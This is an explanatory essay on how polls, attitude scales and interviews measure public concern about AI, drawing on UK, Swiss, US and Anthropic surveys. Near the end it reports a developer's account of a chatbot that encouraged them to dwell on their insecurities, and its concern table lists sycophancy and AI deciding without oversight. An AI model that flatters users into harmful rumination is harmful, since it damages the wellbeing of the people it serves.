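The eight uses in the UK survey differ in many ways, so comparing them can suggest, but not establish, why one worries people more than another. The obvious explanation is that more is at stake in some uses than in others. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, asked people in Switzerland how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in summer 2023, using quotas and weighting to match the population. Respondents were most willing to accept AI for spotting fake news on a social network and setting insurance premiums, and least willing to accept it for releasing prisoners, stopping a patient's therapy and choosing job applicants to interview. Across all seven decisions, the share of answers calling AI "not acceptable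 at all" rose from 24% to 30% between the two surveys, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

Yet cancer scanning had the best score in the UK, even though the stakes are high. The Swiss result probably differs because the question described a decision made by the AI system itself, whereas a doctor can check a scan result before acting on it. When Baumann and colleagues asked about the best way to make each decision, two-thirds of answers in 2023 favoured some combination of human and AI, and 26% favoured a human alone. Similarly, UK respondents' most common concern about scans, welfare assessment and facial recognition was that professionals would stop using their own judgment.

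High stakes can even make people more willing to use a product. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 US adults about AI agents that respond to people's feelings and social situations. They combined four situations with three kinds of agent: a chatbot, an autonomous robot and a remotely operated robot. Participants most wanted an agent that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls, and least wanted one that suggests a break when they are overwhelmed with work. On a scale from 0 to 1, their willingness to seek out the service ranged from 0.71 for a chatbot that reports falls to 0.43 for a remotely operated robot that suggests breaks.

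Participants were also consistently more in favour of the services existing for other people than of using them themselves, by 0.20 points on average, perhaps because they had no need for them. The researchers told everyone to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average human, which removes worry about errors. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and half used chatbots every day, about twice the share among US adults, so the average ratings are probably more favourable than the public's would be.

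Whether people can choose to use a product is another possible explanation, but it doesn't predict the UK results well. Nobody chooses to have the police scan their face, yet 91% of people saw that as beneficial, while 63% were worried about mental health chatbots, which are voluntary. Respondents may have pictured the police using facial recognition on criminals rather than on themselves. People can decline a chatbot, and many are cutting back on AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, which reports on a June 2026 survey of UK adults. Its co-author Kate Devlin argues that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI.

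Concern also depends on who runs a system and who sees its data. In the UK, 83% of people were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI. Mathur and colleagues asked participants what they would let a home robot record and store. While 76.5% would let an autonomous robot use their speech during a conversation if the data stayed in the home, only 4.5% would allow continuous video from a robot with a human operator if the data went to the cloud. People want a human involved in decisions about them, but participants were less willing to accept the robot with a human operator in every matched comparison, perhaps because they didn't want a stranger watching.

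Counterpoint Research's *AI privacy and security scorecard 2026* reports a similar trade-off among smartphone users. Its survey of 12,225 users in six countries found them willing to let AI agents handle personal data if they had strong safeguards and control.

### Who bears the errors

The UK public approves of facial recognition overall, but some groups are much more concerned about it than others. Overall, 39% of people were concerned, compared with 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people. The survey included 198 Black respondents, which gives a margin of error of about 7 points before allowing for weighting, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 18-point gap between Black people and the public. More than 60% of Black people and of Asian people worried that the system would lead to false accusations, compared with 54% of the public.

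Black people have reason to expect more errors from facial analysis software. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed in 2018 that commercial systems classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. Black people were also more concerned about AI in welfare assessment, at 71% compared with 59% of the public.

General distrust of technology doesn't explain this pattern, because 80% of both Black and Asian respondents saw general chatbots as beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Black people's net benefit scores were lower for most other uses, but the differences were no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for income, education and other characteristics. Low income remained significant for most uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that people with little money may fear unfair decisions about benefits or loans, but it didn't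 test that explanation.

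## How questions, samples and scales shape the answer

How much concern people report depends on whether the question names a product, which answers it offers, how the pollster finds respondents and how it decides who counts as worried. Comparing surveys that asked the same population different questions at about the same time can show how much these choices matter. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), published on the website Our World in Data, compares five American surveys in this way. It leaves out opt-in panels and uses only surveys that select people at random and publish their full wording.

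### Five questions to one public

One of the five was Pew Research Center's question about excitement and concern, most recently asked in its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Another came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which interviewers telephoned 1,397 adults in March. Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center ran two more.

| Survey | What respondents judged | Negative | Middle | Positive | No opinion |
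| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 1% |
| Gallup | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | None |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | Not offered | 34% | 11% |

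Many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. Gallup offered one and Quinnipiac didn't, and Quinnipiac's negative share was 16 points higher than Gallup's and its positive share 25 points higher. If the surveys were otherwise alike, this would mean that many people in Gallup's middle group lean towards a favourable view when pushed to choose. But Quinnipiac also asked about daily life rather than AI in general, and it polled by telephone rather than on the web, so the middle option may not explain the whole difference. To isolate its effect, a pollster would have to remove the middle option for a randomly chosen half of one sample.

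These choices determine whether a reporter can write that most Americans view AI negatively. A majority gave negative answers in the Pew and Quinnipiac surveys, but not in the Gallup and Annenberg ones. The ratio of negative to positive answers also varies, from almost 6 to 1 in Pew's survey to about 1.6 to 1 in Quinnipiac's.

In all five surveys, however, negative answers outnumber positive ones, and the strongest opinions are mostly negative. In the fifth survey, which Ipsos ran for ABC News and the Washington Post, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. In the Annenberg survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one.

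Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, and found that 80% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people were both. Pew makes people weigh the two feelings against each other, which is why its figure for concern is much lower, at 52%. A headline could accurately give the share of "concerned" Americans as 80%, 52%, or 38% if it counted only people who told Quinnipiac they were very concerned.

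Roser's title slightly overstates the case, because gentler questions have drawn at least as many positive answers as negative ones. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, though only 37% called it a good thing for society. A month later, *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (Napolitan News Service, 2025) found that 41% thought AI programs "like ChatGPT" were good for America and 40% thought they were bad. Naming a tool that many respondents use probably made the answers more positive. Both polls surveyed only voters and came before the more negative surveys of 2026.

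Answers also depend on the topic. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that by April 2026, more voters thought AI hurts than helps in people's daily lives, but only by 5 points. On privacy the gap was 50 points. Even small changes in who a question is about can move the result. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, and 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. The two groups largely overlap, so the word "society" may bring other things to mind, such as elections or the job market.

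### How 64% of Americans came to fear job losses

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, runs a survey series on public attitudes called the Anthropic Public Record. Its first results show how much a headline figure can depend on how responses are counted. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64% of Americans worry about AI causing job losses, the most common fear in every state. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025.

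Respondents flagged the harms that concerned them personally from a list of 20 and rated their worry on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted every answer above the lowest point as worried, including point 2, "somewhat worried". After job loss, the most common worries were cognitive dependency, or losing the ability to think without AI (56%), and misinformation (52%). Criminal use and surveillance were also among the most common. People chose criminal use, surveillance and terrorism more often than AI "going rogue".

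Anthropic's summary combines the four upper points, so a reader can't tell how many people were only slightly uneasy about jobs. If the 64% were spread evenly, with 16% on each point, counting only points 3 to 5 would give 48%, points 4 and 5 would give 32%, and the top point alone would give 16%. The real split is probably less even, but a stricter cut-off can make this much difference. In Quinnipiac's figures, concern about AI falls from 80% to 38% when "somewhat concerned" no longer counts.

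The same answers also support a much calmer headline. For 17 of the 20 harms, most respondents said they were not worried.

Anthropic measured hopes differently from worries. It asked people to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases such as cancer. Anthropic warns that this figure isn't comparable with the 64% who worried about job losses, so the two don't show that Americans fear job losses more than they hope for cures. Respondents could pick only three hopes but could worry about all 20 harms. Each harm worried at least a quarter of respondents, and the published figures together imply that the 20 percentages add up to about 600% or more, or an average of about six or more worries per person. If Anthropic had asked for the top three fears instead, the percentages would have added up to 300%, and the average figure would have been at most about half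 as high.

A ranking would have had its own problem, because people with no worries would still have had to name three fears unless the questionnaire included an option for having none.

The survey's margin of error is ±0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of ±0.43 points, and weighting accounts for the difference, so the 51,993 answers are about as precise as 27,000 from a simple random sample. The survey still estimates very precisely how many people would score 2 or higher on this question, but the margin of error doesn't cover the choice of 2 as the cutoff. In the example with evenly spread answers, raising the cutoff by one point changes the result by 16 percentage points, more than 25 times the margin of error.

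The margins of error for individual states are wider, from 2.6 to 9.1 points. Worry about job losses ranged from 57% in Mississippi to 71% in Iowa, but some of the differences between states are probably noise. Even if opinion were identical everywhere, the highest and lowest results from 50 samples of about 1,000 people would differ by roughly 7 points by chance.

### Definitions, order and lists

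Quinnipiac opened its AI questions by describing AI as technology that lets computers do tasks humans typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. A definition like this keeps respondents from picturing very different things, but its examples can also steer their answers. Including a definition may have little effect, since Pew's results hardly changed when it dropped the explanation it used in 2021. That comparison is uncertain, though, because the surveys were a year apart and Pew also changed its term from "artificial intelligence computer programs" to "artificial intelligence (AI)".

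The order of questions and answer options can also affect how people respond. Pew randomly swaps "more excited" and "more concerned", so that neither benefits from coming first, and always puts "equally" last. This doesn't remove the influence of earlier questions. In March, Quinnipiac asked people how concerned they were about AI and whether it was developing faster than they expected before it asked about harm and good. Some people who had just said they were concerned may have felt they should expect harm. A pollster could test for this by reversing the question order for half the sample.

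Critics often complain that describing AI in human terms misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, using Americans recruited through Prolific. In one sitting, participants answered questions about AI, read a set of articles and answered questions again. The articles covered either the language models behind chatbots or recommendation systems, which choose what to show people online. For each topic, some participants read a version with human-like wording, for example that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same text with neutral wording, in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

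The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared 13 outcomes among 815 people who had passed a reading test, including views on AI's overall impact and on whether humans will lose control of it. The data favoured no effect for 12 outcomes and were inconclusive for the last. A small effect could still build up over years of reading the news, which a single session can't show.

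The subject of the articles made more difference. After a separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, they took a more negative view of its impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their opinions on whether AI will replace human workers barely changed. Hou and colleagues compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers expected. Still, the result suggests that a poll taken after a week of alarming news, or after a series of questions about danger, could record more concern than usual.

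A question can also put a worry into people's minds. Quinnipiac's September poll, also titled *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers for their biggest worry, only 3% raised such a threat unprompted. The groups and questions differ, but part of the gap surely arises because Quinnipiac's question mentioned the danger.

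Quinnipiac then asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. The question didn't offer the option of expecting no harm, and only 2% volunteered that answer. The survival question let respondents say they were not concerned, and 25% did. People seldom give an answer they aren't offered, though the two questions also concern different degrees of harm, so the figures needn't match.

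Poll results also depend on which reasons people are offered. In its March poll, Quinnipiac gave people who opposed an AI data center in their community three possible reasons. Electricity costs were part of the reason for 72%, water use for 64% and noise for 41%. Dislike of AI itself wasn't on the list, so the poll didn't measure how common that reason was.

Some people also tend to agree with any statement they are given, which survey researchers call agreement bias. A questionnaire made up of statements such as "AI will take control away from humans" would therefore exaggerate concern, and one full of praise for AI would exaggerate enthusiasm. Pew avoids this by naming both feelings in its question instead of asking people to agree with a statement. Researchers who prefer statements can write half of them in favour of AI and half against, so that someone who agrees with everything scores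 in the middle.

### Careless, fake and simulated respondents

An opt-in panel can give misleading results even when the question is good. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. Opt-in panels usually reward people for completing surveys, and some respondents click through without reading.

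Careless answers distort small percentages far more than large ones. If 18% of respondents agreed with everything, a true figure of 3% would appear as 20%, nearly seven times too high. A true figure of 52% would appear as 61%, a much smaller relative error. The Public Record's 64% for job losses is therefore less vulnerable than its small figures, such as the 6% of people who use AI every day both at work and in their personal lives.

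The Public Record weights its sample by state, age, gender, education and race. Unlike Pew, it does not weight by how often people use the internet. Anthropic describes the people it surveyed as the internet population but weights them to match all US residents aged 16 and over. The results therefore represent all these residents only if people who are offline think like demographically similar people who join online panels.

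Researchers screen for careless respondents. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and excluded 111 (18%). Of these, 79 couldn't describe the study as instructed, 31 finished in under two minutes, and one gave a year of birth that didn't match their age. In a later study, they asked 353 people to name the vegetable in a large photograph of an eggplant, and six failed.

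Stein and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone in the later study who took less than four minutes, which would have removed 81 more people. They lowered the limit to three minutes and removed 30. Repeating the analysis with the four-minute limit made no important difference, but deciding who counts as a genuine respondent still took considerable judgment.

These checks were designed to catch inattentive people and simple bots. Current chatbots can identify an eggplant and summarise a study, and someone who pastes questions into one can wait as long as necessary before submitting, so passing the checks no longer shows that a person wrote the answers. Hou and colleagues made their articles harder to copy or screenshot, which gives some protection. Live telephone interviews such as Quinnipiac's make it hard to consult a chatbot, but they cost more, and people may be less candid with an interviewer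 than on a web form.

Some researchers now replace human respondents with a language model, which they ask to answer as a person with a given profile would. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested this on questions about AI from the 2024 Eurobarometer, a survey the European Union runs in its member states. They gave four language models details about each of more than 10,000 real respondents, such as country, age, occupation and trust in institutions, and compared the models' answers with the real ones.

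The language models' simulated answers matched individuals' real answers weakly, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.40, where 1 would be a perfect match. Conventional statistical models trained on other respondents' real answers reached 0.46 to 0.54. The language models did better on broad patterns than on individual answers. Several got the order of age and education groups largely right, and some reproduced differences between countries.

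All four language models gave less favourable answers than the real respondents about workplace uses of AI, such as monitoring staff or deciding whom to hire. The average gap was between 0.26 and 0.69 points on a scale from 1 to 4. A researcher who relied on the models would have overstated public hostility to AI at work.

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously positive about simulated samples and argue that their value depends on how they are used. Such samples could help to test a draft questionnaire, for example, but they are a poor way to find out whether concern is rising, because a model's answers draw on what people wrote before its training ended. The researchers took their profiles from real respondents, so the test doesn't show whether a model could build a representative population on its own.

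### How researchers build an attitude scale

Psychologists often measure attitudes with a set of statements rather than a single question. To build one such set, the ATTARI-12 scale, Stein and colleagues wrote 24 statements about AI and discarded those that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to others, which left 12. Four cover what people think about AI, four what they feel and four how they would act. In each group, two statements are favourable and two unfavourable. Respondents read an explanation of AI and rate each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The researchers reverse the ratings of the unfavourable statements, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a high score always means a favourable attitude.

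Researchers then check whether the statements measure one attitude or several. They use factor analysis, as Slovic and his colleagues did with their nine risk characteristics. A researcher proposes a structure, such as one attitude behind all 12 answers, and calculates how well it reproduces the correlations in the data. A common measure of fit, the comparative fit index, has a maximum of 1, and many researchers treat values above 0.90 as good. For ATTARI-12, a structure with a single attitude had a fit of only 0.85. When Stein and colleagues added a second factor for the unfavourable statements, the fit rose to 0.98.

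They attributed the second factor to wording. It accounted for 21% of the variation the answers shared, and the general attitude accounted for the other 79%, so they concluded that one total score is good enough. Agreement bias would produce such a wording effect, because people who agree with everything give inconsistent answers to favourable and unfavourable statements.

The most widely adapted scale, the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), treats positive and negative attitudes to AI as separate. It has 12 positive statements, such as that AI can bring new economic opportunities, and 8 negative ones, such as that people use AI to spy on others. Its developers, Schepman and Rodway, advise against combining the two sets into one score. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues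 (2025) gave a Spanish translation to 644 people. A model with a single attitude fitted their answers very badly (fit score 0.63), and a model with one positive and one negative attitude fitted better (0.85).

The disagreement matters most for people with mixed feelings. On ATTARI-12, someone who strongly agrees with every statement, positive and negative, averages 3, and so does someone with no opinion who ticks the middle box throughout. On GAAIS, the first person would get the most favourable score on the positive part and the least favourable on the negative part, while the second would get 3 on both. GAAIS can therefore separate ambivalence from indifference, which Pew's middle option can't do. But if Stein and colleagues are right about wording effects, part of what GAAIS records as ambivalence is a habit of agreeing.

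Researchers also check whether a scale gives consistent results. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which compares the variance (the spread) of people's total scores with the variances of the separate items:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item also score high on the others, the total scores vary more and alpha approaches 1. ATTARI-12 had an alpha of 0.93.

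The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has only five items, three on fear and two on acceptance. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026) reports alphas of 0.66 for fear and 0.65 for acceptance, much lower than for ATTARI-12. Most of the difference arises because ATAI is shorter. If the two acceptance items each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.48, the variance of their total is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.48 = 2.96, and alpha is 2 × (1 − 2 / 2.96) = 0.65. With 12 items that correlate just as strongly, the variance of the total would be 12 + 132 × 0.48 = 75.4, and alpha would be 12/11 × (1 − 12 / 75.4) = 0.92, almost the same as for ATTARI-12.

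A scale can have a high alpha even if it measures more than one thing. Arees and colleagues got an alpha of 0.85 for their whole Spanish scale, although their factor analysis showed that one attitude couldn't explain the answers.

Another test of a survey measure is whether people answer it consistently over time. Stein and colleagues gave ATTARI-12 to 150 German students twice, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked largely the same Americans about AI's expected impact twice in 2026, about four months apart, and found a correlation of 0.64. The longer gap may explain some of the difference. Annenberg's use of a single question may also contribute, because random errors in a person's answers partly cancel out across ATTARI-12's 12 statements.

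To test a scale's validity, researchers compare it with measures that it should and shouldn't resemble. ATTARI-12 scores had a correlation of 0.68 with attitudes to robots, but only 0.04 with a measure of how much people try to give respectable answers. These comparisons are mostly with other questionnaires, so they show that the scale is related to similar attitudes but give little evidence of what people do.

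A well-built scale also can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The Mechanical Turk workers in Stein and colleagues' two American studies scored 3.66 and 3.60 on average, on the favourable side of the neutral 3, while random samples of Americans lean negative.

Before comparing groups, researchers need to check that the scale works the same way in each one, which is called measurement invariance. Suppose people in two countries have the same overall attitude to AI, but those in one are readier to agree that AI is used for spying, perhaps because of a surveillance scandal. That country would score as more negative without being so. Researchers check for this in four increasingly strict stages, testing whether the items group together in the same way, whether each item is equally strongly related to the attitude, whether people with the same attitude give the same average answer to each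 item, and whether the leftover random variation is equal. Arees and colleagues concluded that their Spanish scale passed when they compared men and women. They didn't test whether it matches the English original, and they had dropped four of the 20 items that were only weakly related to the rest, so Spanish and British GAAIS scores come from different sets of statements.

### One label for many scales

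Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, found 298 studies that developed, adapted or tested AI questionnaires between 2022 and June 2026, of which 51 measured attitudes to AI. The scales in those 51 studies had between 4 and 44 items and between one and six dimensions. Scales with two dimensions were the most common, appearing in 22 studies.

Scales with the same number of dimensions often measured different things. The two dimensions of GAAIS are positive and negative attitudes, while those of another scale are AI's clinical benefits and its effects on operations and the workforce. One three-dimensional scale separates thoughts, feelings and behaviour, and another, for engineers, covers avoiding harm, transparency and privacy. When two studies of "attitudes toward AI" reach opposite results, they may have surveyed different populations or measured different attitudes.

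Of the 51 studies, 27 introduced a new scale. Olpak argues that researchers should do this only when existing scales leave a clear gap, and should otherwise compare and test the scales they have. Sixteen of the studies used samples from Turkey, and only three used samples from the United States. Olpak searched only for English-language articles with certain words in their titles, so he will have missed some scales. He also didn't rate the quality of those he found, so the review shows that the scales differ but not which one is best.

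### Whether flawed surveys can still show a trend

Tahaei and colleagues object, more basically, that respondents have little say in the questions in surveys about AI. They reviewed 44 papers and reflected on their own pilot survey in six countries. The median study in the review had 607 participants. In 11 papers, none of the authors came from the country where the research took place, and only six papers had any authors from the Global South. Tahaei and colleagues place surveys on a well-known ladder of citizen participation, where consulting people is the fourth of eight rungs, below giving them a part in decisions.

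A survey that claims to represent a nation can still give unreliable figures for a minority. In health research, two such British surveys put the smoking rate among Bangladeshi women at 1% and 6%. They didn't disagree in this way about people who identified as European, the majority group, and the problem didn't show in the national totals.

The best defence of polls is that a flawed question can still show change. If a question overstates concern by 10 points every year, the poll will show 62% when the truth is 52% and 65% when the truth is 55%, but the 3-point rise will be correct. The overall result can also stay stable when individual answers change. In the Annenberg surveys, many people gave a different answer the second time, but the share expecting a negative impact only went from 42% to 39%, well within the margin of error. When several pollsters using different questions and methods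 find the same change, as they did when young adults' opinion became more negative, any one question is unlikely to be the cause.

Polls with errors can still measure changes in concern accurately, but only if the errors stay the same. Pollsters can keep their wording and methods constant, but they can't control what people understand by "AI". In 2021, many respondents may have thought of voice assistants or robots, and by 2026 chatbots had become the most common association. Some of the rise in concern since 2021 could therefore be a real change in opinion that came from people judging a different technology, rather than changing their minds about the same one.

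The defence does not help with comparisons between groups either. An error that is the same every year cancels out when a pollster compares two years, but it cancels out between two ethnic groups or two countries only if it is the same for both, and the smoking surveys show that it may not be. Tahaei and colleagues want the people being surveyed to help write the questions, which could reveal such misunderstandings early. But answers to a new question can't be compared directly with answers to the old one. A pollster can reduce this problem by asking half of the sample the old version and half the new one for a year, and using the difference to link the two series.

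## Interviews and open-ended answers

Open-ended questions let people describe in their own words what worries them about AI, which gives them more say in a study of concern. An interviewer can also ask them to explain what they mean or give an example. But someone has to read and sort the answers before anyone can count them, which until recently kept most interview studies small.

### What a fixed list leaves out

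Even a long list of worries can miss common ones. In October 2025, Travis M. asked 403 Americans to rate 16 concerns about AI for the website Clearer Thinking (*Study Report*). The list came largely from worries that people had expressed online, but Travis M. acknowledges that it left out environmental harm from AI and children's access to inappropriate content. It also omitted ordinary mistakes by chatbots, which were the most common concern two months later when Anthropic asked tens of thousands of its users an open-ended question.

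Open answers also show why people hold a view. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) had an AI system interview 571 people in Germany about migration, then gave them a standard questionnaire on the subject. On an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it, supporters of the SPD and FDP parties gave fairly similar average answers, about 5 and 6.5. In the interviews, however, social cohesion took up 19% of what SPD supporters said about migration and 9% of what FDP supporters said. Wuttke and colleagues present these contrasts as illustrations, not as estimates for the population. People who are equally worried about AI could also have different reasons.

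People sometimes raise topics a researcher would probably not have listed. When an AI interviewer asked 466 Americans what gives their lives meaning, pets came up as often as religion and spirituality (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025, *Conversations at Scale*).

In open-ended answers, people mention only what comes to mind, so someone who doesn't bring up privacy may still care about it a good deal. If 13% of people raise privacy in an interview, the share who would say they worry about it when asked directly is almost certainly higher.

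### How researchers code answers

Researchers turn open answers into numbers by coding them, which means labeling each passage that expresses a particular idea. They often begin by reading some transcripts and noting recurring ideas. They then group similar ideas into themes and write a codebook, which defines each code so that everyone applies it the same way.

*When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) analysed 15 conversations with people who had tried an AI interviewer. Two researchers separately coded the same three transcripts, merged their codes into one codebook, then divided the other twelve transcripts between them and checked each other's work. Interviewers often stop recruiting when new interviews yield few new themes, a point called theoretical saturation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) aimed for saturation in its 57 interviews with people who work in AI. Saturation suggests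 that the list of themes is nearly complete, but it gives little information about how common each theme is in the population.

A software developer who took part in Anthropic's study published the full transcript in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. The AI interviewer asked whether AI might develop in ways that conflict with the developer's vision or values. The developer was scared by tools that produce impressive work from almost no input, because careful instructions might then make no difference. The developer also disliked products that rewrite what users type, and asked, "If I'm not driving the conversation, why am I in it?"

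Using the categories that Anthropic later published, a coder would probably label the complaint about rewriting "autonomy and agency", which covers loss of human control. The fear that one's own effort adds nothing fits "meaning and creativity". The developer also said that some AI enthusiasts want autonomous systems to replace large parts of the economy, and disagreed with them. This is harder to label, because one coder might choose "jobs and economy" while another might decide that it isn't a worry about employment.

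Researchers therefore measure how often coders agree. A simple percentage can mislead, especially for rare themes, so many use Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to Cronbach's alpha), which allows for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two coders each find a rare worry in 50 of 1,000 interviews, but they have only 25 of those interviews in common. They agree on 950 interviews, or 95%, mostly because neither found the worry there. If each had picked 50 interviews at random, they would have disagreed on about 95, so Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 50/95 = 0.47. Researchers conventionally want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

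AI systems now do much of the work of coding interview answers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher developed the codes by reading the transcripts, then used Claude to sort some of the answers, with "unsure" as an option. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) compared AI ratings of 100 interview excerpts with 2,400 human judgments. Agreement with the typical human rating, measured by average alpha, was 0.74 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rewording the instructions lowered GPT-5.4's figure to 0.71 or 0.67, depending on the wording. The ratings measured the quality of the answers, not their themes, but they suggest that a model can code about as consistently as people do and that its results depend somewhat on its instructions.

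### Anthropic's interviews with 80,508 Claude users

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes the largest interview study of hopes and worries about AI. For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. The 80,508 participants lived in 159 countries and used 70 languages.

The AI interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and made up its own follow-up questions during the interview. According to the developer's transcript, it said the interview would take 10 to 15 minutes. It asked what the developer had last used a chatbot for, what AI should do if the developer "could wave a magic wand", and whether AI had ever been a step towards that wish. It asked about concerns only after these questions.

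Anthropic used Claude to sort the transcripts as well. It put each person's main hope into a single category but allowed any number of concerns. The most common hope was doing better or more meaningful work (18.8%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with organising daily life (13.5%). Of all respondents, 81% said AI had already taken a step towards what they hoped for. These were the most common concerns:

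| Concern | Examples | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliability | Invented facts, time spent checking answers | 26.7% |
| Jobs and economy | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages | 22.3% |
| Autonomy and agency | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive | 21.9% |
| Loss of thinking skills | Over-reliance, students avoiding learning | 16.3% |
| Governance | Missing laws, unclear liability | 14.7% |
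| Misinformation | Deepfakes, propaganda | 13.6% |
| Surveillance and privacy | Tracking, misuse of data | 13.1% |
| Malicious use | Hacking, fraud, weapons | 13.0% |
| Meaning and creativity | Human expression losing its value | 11.7% |
| Too many restrictions | AI refusing legitimate requests | 11.7% |
| Wellbeing and dependency | Isolation, compulsive use | 11.2% |
| Sycophancy | AI agreeing too readily, encouraging delusions | 10.8% |
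| Existential risk | Uncontrollable AI, human extinction | 6.7% |

Respondents voiced 2.3 concerns on average. About 11% voiced none, and they tended to see AI as a neutral tool, like electricity or the internet, or to trust people to solve problems as they arose. Bias and discrimination (5%), environmental costs (4%), harm to children and other vulnerable groups (3%) and several other concerns ranked below the 13 main categories.

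Unreliability was the most common concern, and many people mentioned it alongside other worries. But a person can find a chatbot's mistakes irritating and still like using it, and concern about jobs and the economy was the best predictor of how negative a person was about AI overall.

In Sub-Saharan Africa, 18% of respondents had no concerns, compared with 8% in North America. Surveillance came up most in Western Europe (17%), and respondents in East Asia mentioned loss of thinking skills more often than average (18%) and governance less often (12%). Like the Ipsos results, these figures come from online volunteers, who differ from the general population more in some countries than in others.

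### Harms seen and harms expected

Anthropic also analysed five pairs of benefits and harms, such as learning and the loss of thinking skills. For each pair, it counted the people who discussed the benefit or the harm anywhere in the interview, and noted whether they had seen it or only expected it. Seeing it meant experiencing or directly observing it, not reading about it in the news. The figures therefore separate reports of harm from worries about future harm.

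| Harm | Mentioned | Had seen it | Expected it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unreliability | 37% | 29% | 8% |
| Time savings that prove illusory | 18% | 17% | 1% |
| Loss of thinking skills | 17% | 8% | 9% |
| Emotional dependence | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Job displacement | 18% | 4% | 14% |

Almost four in five people who discussed unreliability had experienced it themselves, compared with fewer than one in four of those who discussed job displacement. Part of this gap exists because some harms become visible sooner than others. A user can catch a false answer within minutes, but an employer may take years to replace a worker, and people may not notice their own thinking getting worse. Anthropic says the long-term worries are speculative because AI adoption is at an early stage, and that this is not a judgment about AI's eventual effects.

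The "seen" figures don't measure how many people suffered each harm, because they include what respondents observed in others. Among teachers, 24% had seen a loss of thinking skills, presumably in their students, and several teachers may have described the same student.

In every pair of a benefit and a harm except the one involving unreliability, more people mentioned the benefit. Half mentioned saving time and 33% mentioned learning, almost all of them from experience. People often mentioned both the benefit and the harm. Respondents who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely to fear becoming dependent on it.

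Unreliability is 27% in the ranking and 37% here because Anthropic counted it in two ways. The ranking covers answers to one question, about ways AI could be developed that would conflict with the person's vision or values. The 37% includes everyone who discussed unreliability in substance anywhere in the interview. The question about concerns is about the future, so a current fault is easier to bring up elsewhere, such as when explaining why AI has yet to fulfil a hope.

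Something similar happened in the developer's interview. When asked at the end whether there was anything to add, the developer described a period of stress and illness in which a chatbot had encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, which left them in a bad state for days. The developer reported this harm outside the answer about concerns, so the ranking would have missed it.

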